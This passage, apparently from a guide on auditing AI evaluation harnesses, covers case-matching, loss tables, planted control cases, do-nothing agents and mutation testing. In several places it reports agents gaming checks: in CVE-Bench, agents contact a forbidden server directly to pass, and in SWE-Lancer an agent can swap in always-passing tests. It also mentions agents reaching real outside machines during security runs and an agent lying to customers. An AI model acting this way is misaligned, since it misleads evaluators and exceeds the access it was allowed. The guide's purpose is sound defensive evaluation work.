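The second test can't be exhaustive, since IPv4 alone has about 4.3 billion addresses. The harness can try a few outside machines, preferably ones the evaluators own, and a developer can check that the firewall refuses every address not on the list. The harness should try both names and numeric addresses, because if only name lookup is blocked, every request by name fails and the network looks closed, although numeric addresses still work.

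If the program that makes the connections is broken, no outside machine will answer, and the second test will pass without having checked anything. The first test will expose the fault because the target won't answer either. The harness should not start unless both tests pass.

If the connection was open in every run of Irregular's affected environments, a single attempt to reach an outside machine would have revealed it. Searching transcripts for the consequences takes far more work. If one run in 10,000 reaches a real organisation, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including such a run, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 transcripts.

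The January run also shows why the harness should repeat the target test during the run. The target became unreachable only after the agent had changed its address, so a test at the start could have passed. The harness should end the run when the target stops responding. Developers should also test the agent's quit command before the run.

An evaluation with deliberate internet access will always fail the second test. Irregular argues that some access is necessary for realism because real attackers use the internet. But Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Evaluators can keep the connection closed by copying tools onto the simulated network before the run, but this limits the agent to the tools they thought to include.

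## Matching the cases in to the cases out at every stage

The network tests before a security run compare the machines an agent can reach with the machines it is meant to reach. A harness can compare test cases in the same way, at every stage from the dataset to the score:

1. Before the run, someone writes a list of the intended cases from a source that doesn't depend on the selector.
2. Each case gets a permanent identifier and a content hash.
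3. Every stage records the identifiers that enter it and the identifiers that leave it.
4. Every identifier that enters a stage without leaving it needs a recorded reason.
5. The harness stops the run if a set is empty, if a loss has no reason, or if losses exceed a limit that the developer chose beforehand.

A content hash is a short string calculated from the text of a case. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so comparing hashes shows whether the case that arrived under a given identifier still has the same content. The hash should cover the reference answer as well as the question. A case's position in the file is a poor identifier, because deleting the third record makes the fourth record the new third.

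*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results. Each case-level record must have an identifier and can include a hash for matching cases whose identifiers are unstable. But the case-level file is optional, so a result can enter the shared database as an aggregate score whose cases nobody can match. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results.

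### Equal totals, different cases

Suppose a harness sends 500 cases to a model in 25 batches of 20. Two batches time out, and a bug makes the retry code resend the batch before each one instead. The harness still scores 500 answers, but 40 cases appear twice and 40 never appear.

The model solved 380 of the 460 cases it received, including 36 of the 40 that appear twice. The harness counts those 36 twice, so it reports a score of (380 + 36) / 500, or 83.2%. The 40 missing cases timed out because they were long, and the model would have solved only 10 of them, so the correct score is (380 + 10) / 500, or 78%.

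Comparing totals reveals nothing, since 500 went in and 500 came out. The range for missing cases also goes wrong if the developer relies on the total, because it then has a width of zero. With the correct count of 460 distinct cases, it runs from 76% to 84%. Comparing identifiers exposes both the 40 missing cases and the 40 duplicates:

```
function compare(expected, received, reasons, max_loss):
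    # expected: maps each identifier to its content hash
    # received: one (identifier, hash) pair per record
    # reasons:  maps each dropped identifier to a reason

    if expected is empty or received is empty:
        stop("nothing to compare")

    counts      = how often each identifier occurs in received
    missing     = identifiers in expected but not in counts
    extra       = identifiers in counts but not in expected
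    duplicates  = identifiers with a count above 1
    changed     = identifiers in both whose hashes differ
    unexplained = identifiers in missing without a reason

    if any of extra, duplicates, changed, unexplained is not empty:
        stop("cases do not match", and list them)
    if size(missing) / size(expected) > max_loss:
        stop("too many losses")
```

The test for empty sets comes first because an empty list matches an empty result, so the comparison would pass without checking any cases. If the evaluation runs each case several times, the identifier has to include the attempt number, or every repeat will look like a duplicate. The hash comparison only makes sense for content that a stage should leave unchanged. When a stage builds a prompt from a case, it can pass on the original case's hash, but somebody still has to check that the prompt contains what it should.

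Each stage needs two comparisons. Comparing its output with its input shows whether that stage lost cases, and comparing its output with the original list shows how losses accumulate. If five stages each lose 2% of the cases they receive, the run loses 9.6% of the original list.

The limit on lost cases should depend on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. If two models each lose 1% of their cases, the missing results could shift the difference between their scores by up to 2 percentage points, so a developer who wants to detect a two-point difference needs a limit well below 1%. This limit applies to cases lost through failures such as timeouts. A filter that is supposed to remove most of its input needs a separate limit, based on how many cases the developer expects it to remove.

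### Reasons for missing cases

A reason is useful only if it separates causes that call for different treatment. For example, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, penalises a wrong answer but leaves a question out of the average if there is no prediction for it. A system can therefore keep a perfect score by omitting the answers it would get wrong.

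The revised program in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* scores a missing identifier as zero. It treats an explicitly empty answer differently, because some questions have no answer, and for those an empty list is correct. The harness has to record whether a reply was empty or never arrived, since the two can't be distinguished at a later stage if both become a blank field.

Data can also be missing because it never existed. *Forage V2* (2026), a study of agents that collect data, describes a run in which six proteins had no entry for biological pathways and one had none for variants. A check against UniProt, the public protein database, confirmed that the entries don't exist. Without that check, the harness would have reported failures and sent the agents to look for the data again.

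The reason must also reach the person who uses the result. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) gives a strict test of this for programs that use language models to find security flaws in code. The test covers only what a user receives, such as the report and the files that the documentation lists as outputs. A program has disclosed a loss if this material identifies the dropped item, or if it includes a count of skipped items that changed because of the loss and that the user can connect to the dropped item.

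A smaller total does not meet this standard. If a report lists 7 files instead of 8, the user can't tell which file is missing, or even that the program dropped one. OpenAnt, a program from Evron's own company, printed its count of skipped files only to the error stream. Someone reading the report never sees that count, so Evron classifies the loss as silent. The retry fault is even harder to notice, because the total stays the same.

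*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) goes further and says nobody should mark a run complete until someone has audited the dropped cases. It objects to a tool that favours keeping items but has no list, count or log of what it removes. A cautious filter probably removes fewer good cases, but nobody can check this without a list of what it removed.

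### From exclusion rates to a loss table

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) followed much of this procedure in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, which tests whether a model's responses are consistent with each other. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers its own version. They drew the questions at random before any step that depended on a model, and gave the same questions to all ten models. If a question failed a precondition for a model, they logged the reason and excluded that model-question pair from the score without drawing a replacement.

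Refusing replacements matters because a replacement, like the retry fault, keeps the total at 500 but changes which cases are included. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) also refused replacements. It drew ten items at random from Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, to see whether their published claims could be replayed. Seven had to stop early, and it kept all seven with a record of what was missing. Replacing them with better-documented evaluations would have made the collection look easier to audit than it is.

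Mancoridis and Hitzig report how often each precondition failed, as a share of the cases that reached it. To turn such rates into a table, start with the intended set and multiply by the share that passes each stage:

n_j = n_{j−1} × (1 − r_j),

where n_j is the number of cases left after stage j and r_j is the exclusion rate there. The table applies their rates for the "none of the above" test to an imaginary set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

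| Stage | Enter | Rate | Excluded | Leave | Share of intended set left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a concept the question relies on | 10,000 | 15.25% | 1,525 | 8,475 | 84.8% |
| Model answers the original question correctly | 8,475 | 13.00% | 1,102 | 7,373 | 73.7% |
| "None of the above" makes sense as an option | 7,373 | 25.17% | 1,856 | 5,517 | 55.2% |

In the table, 45% of the questions drop out. This is less than the sum of the three rates, 53%, because each later rate applies to a smaller group.

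These figures illustrate the method and are not the study's real losses. Mancoridis and Hitzig note that one case can fail several preconditions, but multiplying the rates is valid only if each case leaves once. If the first two rates described the same questions and overlapped completely, 84.8% would pass both stages instead of 73.7%. Using counts avoids this problem, as long as the harness assigns each lost case to the first stage it failed. The 13% also combines wrong answers with errors during grading, which the logs record separately.

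The last column depends on what the study claims to cover. A question for which "none of the above" makes no sense has no valid result on this test, so it arguably doesn't belong in the intended set. Without those 1,856 questions, the intended set is 8,144 and coverage rises to 68%. A question that the model originally answered wrong is different, because it is still valid. Mancoridis and Hitzig say their scores apply only to eligible cases and that this condition can remove harder questions.

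It can also remove different questions for different models, since each model's own answers determine which questions are kept. The published rates combine all ten models, so they don't show how much the sets differ. Because every model started with the same questions, someone with the logs could compare the models on the questions that all of them kept. That set might be small, since only about 5% of the questions would remain if each of the ten models lost 26% independently. More would remain if the models tended to lose the same questions.

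#### Breaking the table down by kind of case

Even a correct total can conceal the loss of an entire category. *Split the Labor* (2026) tests whether software can work out the reason for an outcome from attached sources. It started with 1,000 labelled cases, of which 991 had sources and 162 passed a filter. Of these, 129 went towards estimating rates and only 33 towards the evaluation. (The 129 belong in the table as cases with another use, not as losses.)

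The filter removed every case whose correct label was "not determinable". In those cases the software should decline to answer, so the evaluation can't show whether it declines when it should. *Split the Labor* acknowledges this. A table of case counts at each stage, with one row per label, would have made the problem obvious because the "not determinable" row would end at zero.

*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for a much larger process, which turns code changes on GitHub into software-repair tasks in 11 programming languages. The process started with 137,048 changes. After the stages that build a working environment and read the test logs, 28,513 remained. Quality checks reduced these to 11,133, or 8.1% of the starting set.

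Discarding tasks that don't run is reasonable, but the losses vary greatly by language. The success rate for building environments was 41% for Python and 10% for C#, so the finished benchmark has a different mix of languages from the changes it started with. The published table also combines environment building and log reading in one row, so a reader can't tell how many of the 108,535 changes lost there had a working environment but an unreadable log. Wang and colleagues do report that the benchmark would be about 16% smaller without the software that writes new log parsers, which suggests that log formats matter.

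### Checking meaning between stages

Matching identifiers shows that a case arrived, but the next stage may still misuse it. Many harnesses check the type and format of the data they pass on. The validator for Batzner and colleagues' shared format, for example, checks required fields, data types and allowed values. Such checks catch a missing score or a word where a number should be, but not a valid value that has no effect.

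COMET can ignore its `sparsemax` setting even when the configuration passes validation. The program combines information from several layers of a neural network, and the setting determines how it turns the layers' raw weights into proportions. The `softmax` method gives every layer some weight, while `sparsemax` can give a layer none. According to Zhao and colleagues, two of COMET's model classes accept the setting but don't forward it to the underlying class that applies it, so that class uses `softmax`. Validation doesn't catch this because the field is present, has the right type and contains a permitted value.

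Zhao and colleagues recommend contracts that check meaning. In software engineering, a contract states what must be true before a component starts (a precondition) and after it finishes (a postcondition). For COMET, the postcondition could be that the component applies the method the user chose. Giving the component raw weights of 10 and 0 would test this, whereas rereading the configuration file would not. `sparsemax` turns those weights into exactly 1 and 0, while `softmax` gives the second layer a weight of about 0.00005.

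Some of the reading errors described earlier would also pass a format check but fail a suitable contract:

| Fault | What a format check accepts | What a contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer to judge is missing from a money-laundering prompt | Any text that isn't empty | The prompt contains that transfer's details |
| The BBQ scorer looks for "unknown" in the wrong position | A whole number in the right range | The option at that position means "unknown" |
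| The reasoning-effort setting doesn't reach the host | A permitted value such as "high" | Trial questions produce more reasoning at higher effort |
| The scorer reads `ranking.json` too early | A valid list, even an empty one | The agent has written to the file since the run began |

These contracts are easy to write now that the faults are known. A contract covers only an assumption that somebody has recognised, and most apply to a single benchmark. Existing data-validation tools mostly check types and ranges. Zhao and colleagues describe extending them to the meaning of particular tasks as an open research problem.

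#### Did the whole test suite run?

Wang and colleagues use something close to a postcondition when they build a task. After a test command finishes, a language model reads the terminal output and decides whether the environment works. Its instructions include "scope verification", which means confirming that the command ran all the intended tests and didn't silently stop after an error in one part of the project. This selection check is meant to catch partial losses that a test for empty output would miss.

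Its weakness is that the model's instructions don't list the expected tests, so the model has nothing to compare the output with. If the test runner never found a file, the output may not mention it. The instructions also ask for a field called `allTestsRan`, but the sample answer has `mostTestsRan`. The difference matters because "most" could leave out nearly half the tests. A simple format check would catch the wrong name.

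A list of expected tests would make the check more exact. Every code change in the benchmark adds or edits test files, so a script could extract the test names from the change and look for them in the output. Writing the script to handle 11 languages would take some work, and tests that a program generates while it runs would still be hard to list. The list would also leave out older tests in files that the change didn't touch.

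### Where the list of intended cases comes from

All of this depends on the first step, listing the intended cases independently of the selector. If a faulty selector also produces that list, the list equals S, and both differences, I \ S and S \ I, appear to be empty however bad the selector is. The reference patch in SWE-bench passes for the same reason, since the parser that reads its results also produced the list of required tests.

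Suppose the filter that misses the label "Advanced" because of its capital A selects 300 cases and drops 20. If the developer created the list of expected cases by running the same filter the day before, the list contains the same 300 cases, and the comparison passes. Adding hashes doesn't help, because the 20 lost cases never receive a hash.

The easiest independent source to use is the benchmark publisher's own index. For MATH-500, a developer can download the 500 problems separately and calculate their hashes in a few minutes. This works when the evaluation is supposed to cover the whole dataset, but it can't confirm that the right subset was chosen unless the publisher has listed that subset too.

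When the cases are transcripts of real conversations, another system may have its own record of them. The company that hosts a model usually counts requests for billing, and a developer could compare those records with the stored transcripts to find conversations that the harness never saved. The developer may need another team's permission to get the records, and the two systems need a common identifier, which is much easier to add before the run than afterwards.

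If no such record exists, a second person can write another selector from a written description of the intended set, without seeing the original code. This roughly doubles the work of selection, and someone has to settle the disagreements. The two lists also give an estimate of what both missed. If one contains 460 cases, the other 470, and 440 appear on both, the estimated total is

460 × 470 / 440 ≈ 491.

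The two lists together contain 490 distinct cases, so about one is missing from both. Ecologists use this method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of capture. The method assumes that every case on either list belongs there and that the two selectors make independent mistakes. If both selectors overlook the same unusual label, the estimate will be too low.

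People can also build the list by reading the cases. Reading 500 short questions at one minute each takes a little over eight hours, but reading 10,000 transcripts at three minutes each takes 500 hours, and the readers will make mistakes.

For some evaluations, matching can't show that a filter has removed cases the evaluation is meant to test. In the example of the agent that lies to customers, a developer can list all 10,000 transcripts and record the reason "no keyword found" for each one the keyword filter removes. The table then accounts for every transcript, and every reason is true, but 90 of the 100 transcripts that contain lies never reach the scorer. To find them by matching, the developer would need a list of the transcripts that contain lies, which is what the evaluation is meant to produce.

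## Planting known cases at the start and breaking the selector on purpose

Planted cases can reveal that the keyword filter removes most of the lying transcripts, which matching identifiers can't do. A developer adds transcripts with known lies before the filter and counts how many reach the scorer. This start-to-finish control gives an estimate of coverage, the factor c in the detection formula.

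### Two laboratory precedents

Hospital laboratories use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to detect viruses. A technician extracts genetic material from a sample, converts it to DNA if the virus carries RNA, and puts it in a machine that copies one chosen stretch of DNA many times. If the virus is present, the copies produce a signal. The absence of a signal can mean that the virus is absent, that the extraction failed, or that a substance in the sample blocked the copying.

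A control added just before the copying step can reveal a substance that blocks copying, but not a failed extraction. *Key points of technical review for the registration*, a paper on the approval of coronavirus tests in China, advises against using plasmids (rings of bare DNA) as positive controls because they can't show whether extraction and the conversion from RNA worked.

Ninove, Nougairede and colleagues (2011), in *RNA and DNA Bacteriophages as Molecular Diagnosis Controls in Clinical Virology*, added two phages (viruses that infect only bacteria) as controls to 8,950 patient samples at the start, before extraction. If the test found no patient virus and the phage signal was weak or missing, they repeated the test with a diluted extract. If the repeat was also negative, they recorded the result as "unresolved". They accepted positive results even when the phage signal was weak, since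 a substance that blocks the test can hide a virus but can't produce a false positive.

In tests for DNA viruses, the phage signal was weak or missing in more than 70% of bone marrow samples and of blood samples treated with heparin, which prevents clotting. Some of these samples tested positive for a virus after dilution, and without the phages the laboratory would have called them negative.

The lower rates in the study, such as 10–20% for serum and throat swabs, are harder to interpret. Ninove and colleagues counted a phage signal as weak if it appeared more than one standard deviation later than the average for its series. If the times were normally distributed, about 16% of signals would count as weak even if nothing had gone wrong.

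A harness can use the same rule as the laboratory. If the planted lies don't reach the scorer, the harness reports "unresolved" instead of "no lies found", but it still counts any real lies the scorer found.

The other precedent comes from the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as merging black holes, by measuring how the distances between mirrors change. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of planted signal. A software injection adds a simulated signal to the data during analysis, so it tests only the analysis. A hardware injection moves a mirror, for example with the pressure of laser light, so it tests both the detector and the analysis.

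LIGO uses software injections to measure how well its analyses perform on large numbers of signals, and hardware injections to confirm that the software injections are realistic. Similarly, a harness developer can give thousands of known cases directly to the scorer and enter a smaller number at the start of the harness.

LIGO also measures what it actually injected, using a sensor that monitors the light reflected from the mirror. The injection system can fail too, and during one observing run the system at the Hanford site sometimes stopped without warning. A harness developer should likewise confirm that the planted cases entered the first stage before concluding that a filter dropped them.

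### Finding the stage that loses the cases

A single control at the start can show that cases are disappearing, but not where. *Real-time PCR for detection of Streptococcus suis serotype 2 in cerebrospinal fluid* describes a test whose only control was added before DNA extraction. If the control's signal was weak or missing, either the extraction or the copying of the DNA could have failed, so the researchers repeated both.

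To locate a fault, a developer can enter known cases at successive stages. Suppose a harness has k stages before the scorer, and stage i passes on a share c_i of the true cases it receives. The scorer will flag a known case that enters just before stage j with probability

A_j = c_j × c_{j+1} × … × c_k × s,

where s is the scorer's sensitivity. Dividing A_j by A_{j+1} leaves c_j, the coverage of that one stage.

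In the table, a developer enters the same 60 known lies at four points, in separate runs.

| Entry point | Stages the lies pass through | Lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before loading | Loading, keyword filter, trimming, scorer | 6 of 60 |
| Before the keyword filter | Keyword filter, trimming, scorer | 6 of 60 |
| Before trimming | Trimming, scorer | 57 of 60 |
| At the scorer | Scorer | 57 of 60 |

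The planted lies disappear when they are inserted before the keyword filter and come through when they are inserted after it, so the fault is in the filter. The filter's estimated coverage is 6/57, or about 11%.

A stage that loses every case hides faults in earlier stages. For example, if trimming also lost every case, the first three rows would all show zero, and the developer would find the filter's fault only after repairing the trimming.

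*Applicability of crAssphage, pepper mild mottle virus, and tobacco mosaic virus*, a study of viruses in sewage, added controls at two steps. The overall efficiency for a phage added before extraction fell to 6.4% in one sample, while the efficiency for DNA added at the copying step was at least 55% in every sample. If the sewage affected the copying of both controls equally, extraction and conversion kept at most about 12% (0.064 / 0.55) of the phage's genetic material in that sample.

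A control that is already in the sample can test even earlier steps. Gonçalves-de-Albuquerque, Pessoa e Silva and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking false-negative results in molecular diagnosis*, designed a test for the parasite that causes leishmaniasis. The test also checks for a mammalian gene, which any usable blood sample contains, and for a plasmid that the technician adds partway through extraction. If it finds the plasmid but neither the parasite nor the gene, the DNA had degraded before extraction and the patient has to give blood again. If it finds the gene but not the plasmid, extraction lost DNA, and repeating the extraction is enough.

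The technician adds the plasmid after breaking open the blood cells, so the plasmid can't show whether that step worked. The rules for interpreting the results are also based mostly on reasoning so far, since the researchers developed the test on blood from one healthy person and two healthy dogs.

A harness has an advantage over a laboratory because it can record identifiers between stages. With those records, an evaluator can plant a single case and, if it disappears, find where. Planting cases at several entry points is still useful when a stage keeps no records, as with an outside company's service, or when a case arrives with the right identifier but damaged content.

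### How many planted cases are enough

If the true coverage were below 95%, the probability that all n planted cases arrive would be less than 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. So if all 59 of 59 planted cases arrive, the developer can say with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% for cases like the planted ones. At the same confidence, showing at least 99% coverage takes 299 cases, all of which must arrive, while 10 out of 10 shows only that coverage is at least 74%.

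If even one case is lost, 59 are no longer enough. A developer who decides beforehand to tolerate one loss needs 93.

The calculation assumes that the planted cases are a random sample of the kind of case the developer cares about. A filter with fixed rules treats 59 copies of one transcript identically, so they provide no more evidence than one copy. The filter that misses the label "Advanced", for example, drops 20 of 320 cases. If the 59 planted cases have labels in the same proportions as the real ones, there is about a 98% chance that the filter drops at least one. If the developer types "advanced" on all of them, the filter keeps them all and the developer doesn't discover the fault.

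### When the harness treats planted cases differently

The main objection to planted cases is that a harness may select them for the wrong reason. A file called `planted_lie_07.json` may match a wildcard that real files don't. A tidy planted transcript may pass through a parser that fails on messy real ones. A developer who knows the filter's keywords will probably write lies that contain them. In any of these situations, the harness could select all 59 planted cases and still miss most of the real lies.

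LIGO's injections also differ from real signals, because they push on the detector's mirrors and a real gravitational wave doesn't. But Biwer and colleagues report that the resulting difference in the detector's response is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. Nobody understands as well how a planted lie differs from a real one, so the developer has to make the planted lie as realistic as possible.

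One way to plant a known case is to start from a real, honest transcript and change only the sentences needed to introduce a lie. The software that stores real transcripts should then save the altered one, so that its name, date and format look like those of the others. The list of planted transcripts' identifiers should stay outside the harness, where no selector can read it.

The person who writes the planted lies should not have seen the filter. Some of the lies should be subtle, because a subtle lie can reveal a drop in sensitivity that an obvious one would not. *An innovative tool for moving malaria PCR detection of parasite reservoir* describes controls at both high and low concentrations, with the lowest close to the test's detection limit.

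Planting honest transcripts as well tests whether the filter is responding to the lies or to something else about the planted transcripts. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 real transcripts pass the keyword filter. Nearly all of the 10,000 are honest, so about 10% of the planted honest transcripts, or 6 of 60, should pass too. If 40 pass, something other than a lie is triggering the filter.

The developer can also use real lies that came to light in another way, such as through customer complaints that an employee has confirmed. The harness should have selected those transcripts, and nobody wrote them for the test. But customers complain about the lies they notice, which are probably the more obvious ones. A complaint can also reveal that the company never saved a conversation. *A novel strategy to avoid sensitivity loss in pooled testing* similarly notes that, in coronavirus tests, a human gene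 already in the specimen can show whether somebody collected the swab properly, which a phage added in the laboratory can't do.

#### Keeping planted cases out of the results

*Search for gravitational waves from twelve young supernova remnants* (2020) reports a candidate signal that came from one of LIGO's simulated pulsars. The researchers could identify it because they had a record of the injection.

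Laboratories also mark their controls. *Preparation of MS2 Phage-Like Particles* (Mikel, Vasickova and colleagues, 2016) describes a control virus with an artificial sequence derived from the DNA of two extinct species, which makes it easy to distinguish from anything in a real sample. In a harness, developers can use the separate list of planted identifiers and hashes to distinguish planted cases from real ones. If a developer forgot to remove 60 planted lies from the lying-agent evaluation, the expected number of detections would rise from 9.5 to about 15.

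Planted cases can also change the results for the real ones. Gonçalves-de-Albuquerque and colleagues found that a large amount of parasite DNA could use up the ingredients for copying, so the plasmid gave no signal. Similarly, if a harness keeps only the 100 highest-ranked transcripts, obvious planted lies will push out real transcripts. Running the harness with and without the planted cases shows whether they affect the results for the real ones. Ninove and colleagues made this comparison for their phages and found no significant effect on the detection of two patient viruses.

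### Reference solutions and do-nothing agents

In agent benchmarks, the known case is usually a scripted agent. It is either a reference solution, which should pass, or a do-nothing agent, which returns an empty response and should fail.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, include both a reference solution and a trivial agent in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based the checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks, published reports of faults and their own experience, then applied it to ten of the benchmarks. By their ratings, six of the ten had an automatic reference solution or an equivalent. Only GAIA reported a result for a trivial agent, a search engine.

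The do-nothing agent exposed a fault in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Some of the benchmark's tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. The scorer checks the database's final state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains certain text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes any impossible task that doesn't also require particular text.

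The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that tries to help can change the database when it shouldn't and fail tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, so 38 points shouldn't be subtracted from every airline score.

τ-bench did have a reference solution. On a task where the right action changes nothing, that solution also leaves the database alone and passes, so it can't reveal the problem. Running both scripted agents on each task is more informative:

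| Reference solution | Do-nothing agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The scorer can distinguish a solution from no work |
| Passes | Passes | The task gives credit for doing nothing |
| Fails | Fails | The environment, the scorer or the solution is broken |
| Fails | Passes | The solution makes a harmful change, or the verdicts are reversed |

Reference solutions can also stop working. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, checks for particular elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's measured success rate there by 28 percentage points. OSWorld had no automatic reference solution, and running one regularly would have shown when each task stopped accepting a correct answer.

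A suspiciously high pass rate can also be a clue. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications, for instance by making an application contact a forbidden server. In Zhu and colleagues' trial runs, agents consistently passed this part. The harness checked only whether something had contacted the server, and the agents could contact it directly from the same network. This is a reading error, since the harness counted requests from the wrong machine. After the researchers blocked direct access, the agents' success rate fell by 10%.

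The checklist's yes-or-no ratings are less reliable than its experiments. For example, the checklist gives τ-bench a point for having no implementation vulnerabilities, although an agent can pass more than a third of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing.

#### What the two agents leave unchecked

Both scripted agents replace the model, so they test only the environment and the scorer, and only on the tasks the harness selected. If the harness loads 477 of 500 tasks, the reference solution can still score 100% and the do-nothing agent 0%. The same happens if it loads the tuning tasks instead of the final ones, because those have solutions too. The reference patch in SWE-bench also passes when the parser has left required tests off the list.

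A reference solution and a do-nothing agent both leave the test files alone, so neither shows what happens when an agent interferes with the tests. In SWE-Lancer, another benchmark of programming tasks, an agent can replace the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. The reference solution still passes by solving the task, and the do-nothing agent would presumably still fail.

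A developer can use the reference solutions to check the harness from start to finish by replacing the model with a stand-in. The stand-in receives each prompt through the normal interface, finds the matching task in an independent list of intended tasks and returns that task's reference solution. It will fail if the prompt lacks essential information or belongs to a task outside the list. The developer then compares the solved tasks with the full list to find any that never reached the stand-in. This doesn't test whether the harness calls the right model, since the stand-in replaces the model.

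### Breaking the harness on purpose

If a check has never reported a fault, either the harness has had none or the check doesn't work. Programmers face the same uncertainty about their unit tests, and mutation testing is one way to address it. It creates many copies of a program, puts one small fault in each, such as a "less than" sign changed to "greater than", and counts how many copies fail the tests.

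A developer can do this with selectors. The table shows which checks should react to four deliberate faults.

| Deliberate fault | Scorer control | Comparing totals | Comparing identifiers and hashes | Cases planted before loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter returns nothing | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| An index shift gives each case the next case's reference answer | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if the hash covers the answer | Alarm, if the answers differ |
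| The harness loads a tuning split of the same size as the test split | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm, if the planted cases are in the test split |
| The harness shuffles the identifiers | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, through the hashes | Alarm only if the developer checks each verdict by identifier |

The scorer control misses all four because it enters after them. The other columns show what should happen, but only running the faulty versions shows what the code actually does. An alarm might go to a log that nobody reads, or a later stage might catch the error and continue.

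The developer should first run the harness several times without a fault to make sure the check raises no alarm, because a check that always raises an alarm would also catch every fault. The developer should also confirm that each fault had an effect. If a filter was already letting every case through, removing it changes nothing, so there is nothing to detect.

Small faults need separate trials because a 100% alarm rate on large faults is little evidence that the check will catch small ones. An empty filter is easy to catch, but 59 planted cases have only about a 45% chance of revealing a fault that drops 1% of cases at random.

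### How EnvOS tested its own checks

Developers tend to invent faults they already have checks for. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *EnvOS* by having language models design some of the faults. EnvOS is a framework for testing agents in office software where information changes during the task. In one test, the limit on an insurance policy changes after the agent has read it. If the limit changes before the agent reads it, the test doesn't measure what the researchers intended, although the final result may look normal.

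Before testing a model, EnvOS runs a scripted reference agent that should succeed and deliberately limited agents that should fail. A limited agent that relies on the old value, for example, is a more demanding control than one that does nothing. If EnvOS can't complete a check, it blocks the task instead of counting the check as passed.

Kadu and colleagues then tested the checks that EnvOS makes after a run. They took stored records of finished runs and corrupted some of them. For one set of cases, they gave a GPT-6 chat excerpts from the rules and the format of the records, but not the code or earlier results, and used it to design the cases. They then built the cases themselves, and 36 passed a review by a second chat.

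EnvOS accepted all 10 sound records. It caught 24 of the 26 corrupted ones, though it misidentified the kind of fault in one of those 24, and it gave no verdict on the other two. The task's scorer alone would have accepted 10 of the corrupted records, and a simple log check would have accepted 19.

With so few cases, detecting 24 of 26 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 75% to 99% (a 95% interval). None of the 26 corrupted records was accepted as clean, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. All 10 sound records were accepted, which is compatible with wrongly rejecting up to about 31% of such records. These intervals assume that the cases are a random sample from some larger group of faults, which they are not, because a chatbot invented them.

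EnvOS did much worse when Kadu and colleagues had a Gemini agent design a second set and write the code to create it. EnvOS caught 25 of these 39 corrupted records and accepted 12, or 31%, as clean, well above the 13% limit from the other set. It also rejected 3 of 16 sound records. Some of these apparent errors may not be real, since Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts. The simple log check caught only 4 of the 39 corrupted records.

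The faults were in stored records, so neither set shows whether EnvOS would detect an empty filter or a swapped dataset. Kadu and colleagues also built their own set, in which EnvOS missed a record with part of the agent's run cut off. That fault is much closer to a selection error.

A small constructed set is more useful for finding particular gaps than for estimating a detection rate. When the checks miss a fault in the set, the developer can add a check for it and test again. While developing EnvOS, Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects through their checks and audits, and seven of them were in code that had already produced a verdict on a model's run.

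## Sampling the excluded cases and reading the logs

Planted cases have the unavoidable weakness of being invented. The transcripts a filter has rejected are real, so a developer can also test the filter by reading a random sample of them. Reading only the transcripts that passed is not enough, because they can look excellent even when the filter has rejected most of the lies.

In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of what was relevant to each of 51 requests. They had found 20% on average, according to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020). Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, those documents gave no sign that most of the relevant ones were missing. The search had a precision of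 79% and a recall of 20%. For a filter, recall is the same thing as coverage.

### The elusion test

In US civil cases, each side must give the other relevant documents. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) settled a dispute about how to check a search for such documents. The City of Rockford and another plaintiff were suing a drug company over the price of a medicine, in cases that probably involved millions of documents. Both sides had agreed to search by keyword, but the plaintiffs also wanted the company to read a random sample of the documents that matched no keyword. The company proposed to discuss further keywords only if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that something was missing, which is hard to judge without seeing the unmatched documents.

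The court sided with the plaintiffs. It called the rejected documents the "null set" and defined *elusion* as the share of them that are relevant. The order quotes the lawyer Craig Ball: "Keyword search must be judged both by what it finds and what it misses." The company had objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it. A later ruling in a case between O2COOL and Deal Genius, available on FindLaw, describes a January 2023 order for the same kind of test.

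An elusion rate means little until it is combined with two other numbers. If D is the size of the discard pile, e the elusion rate and F the number of true cases among those the filter kept, then

coverage = F / (F + e × D).

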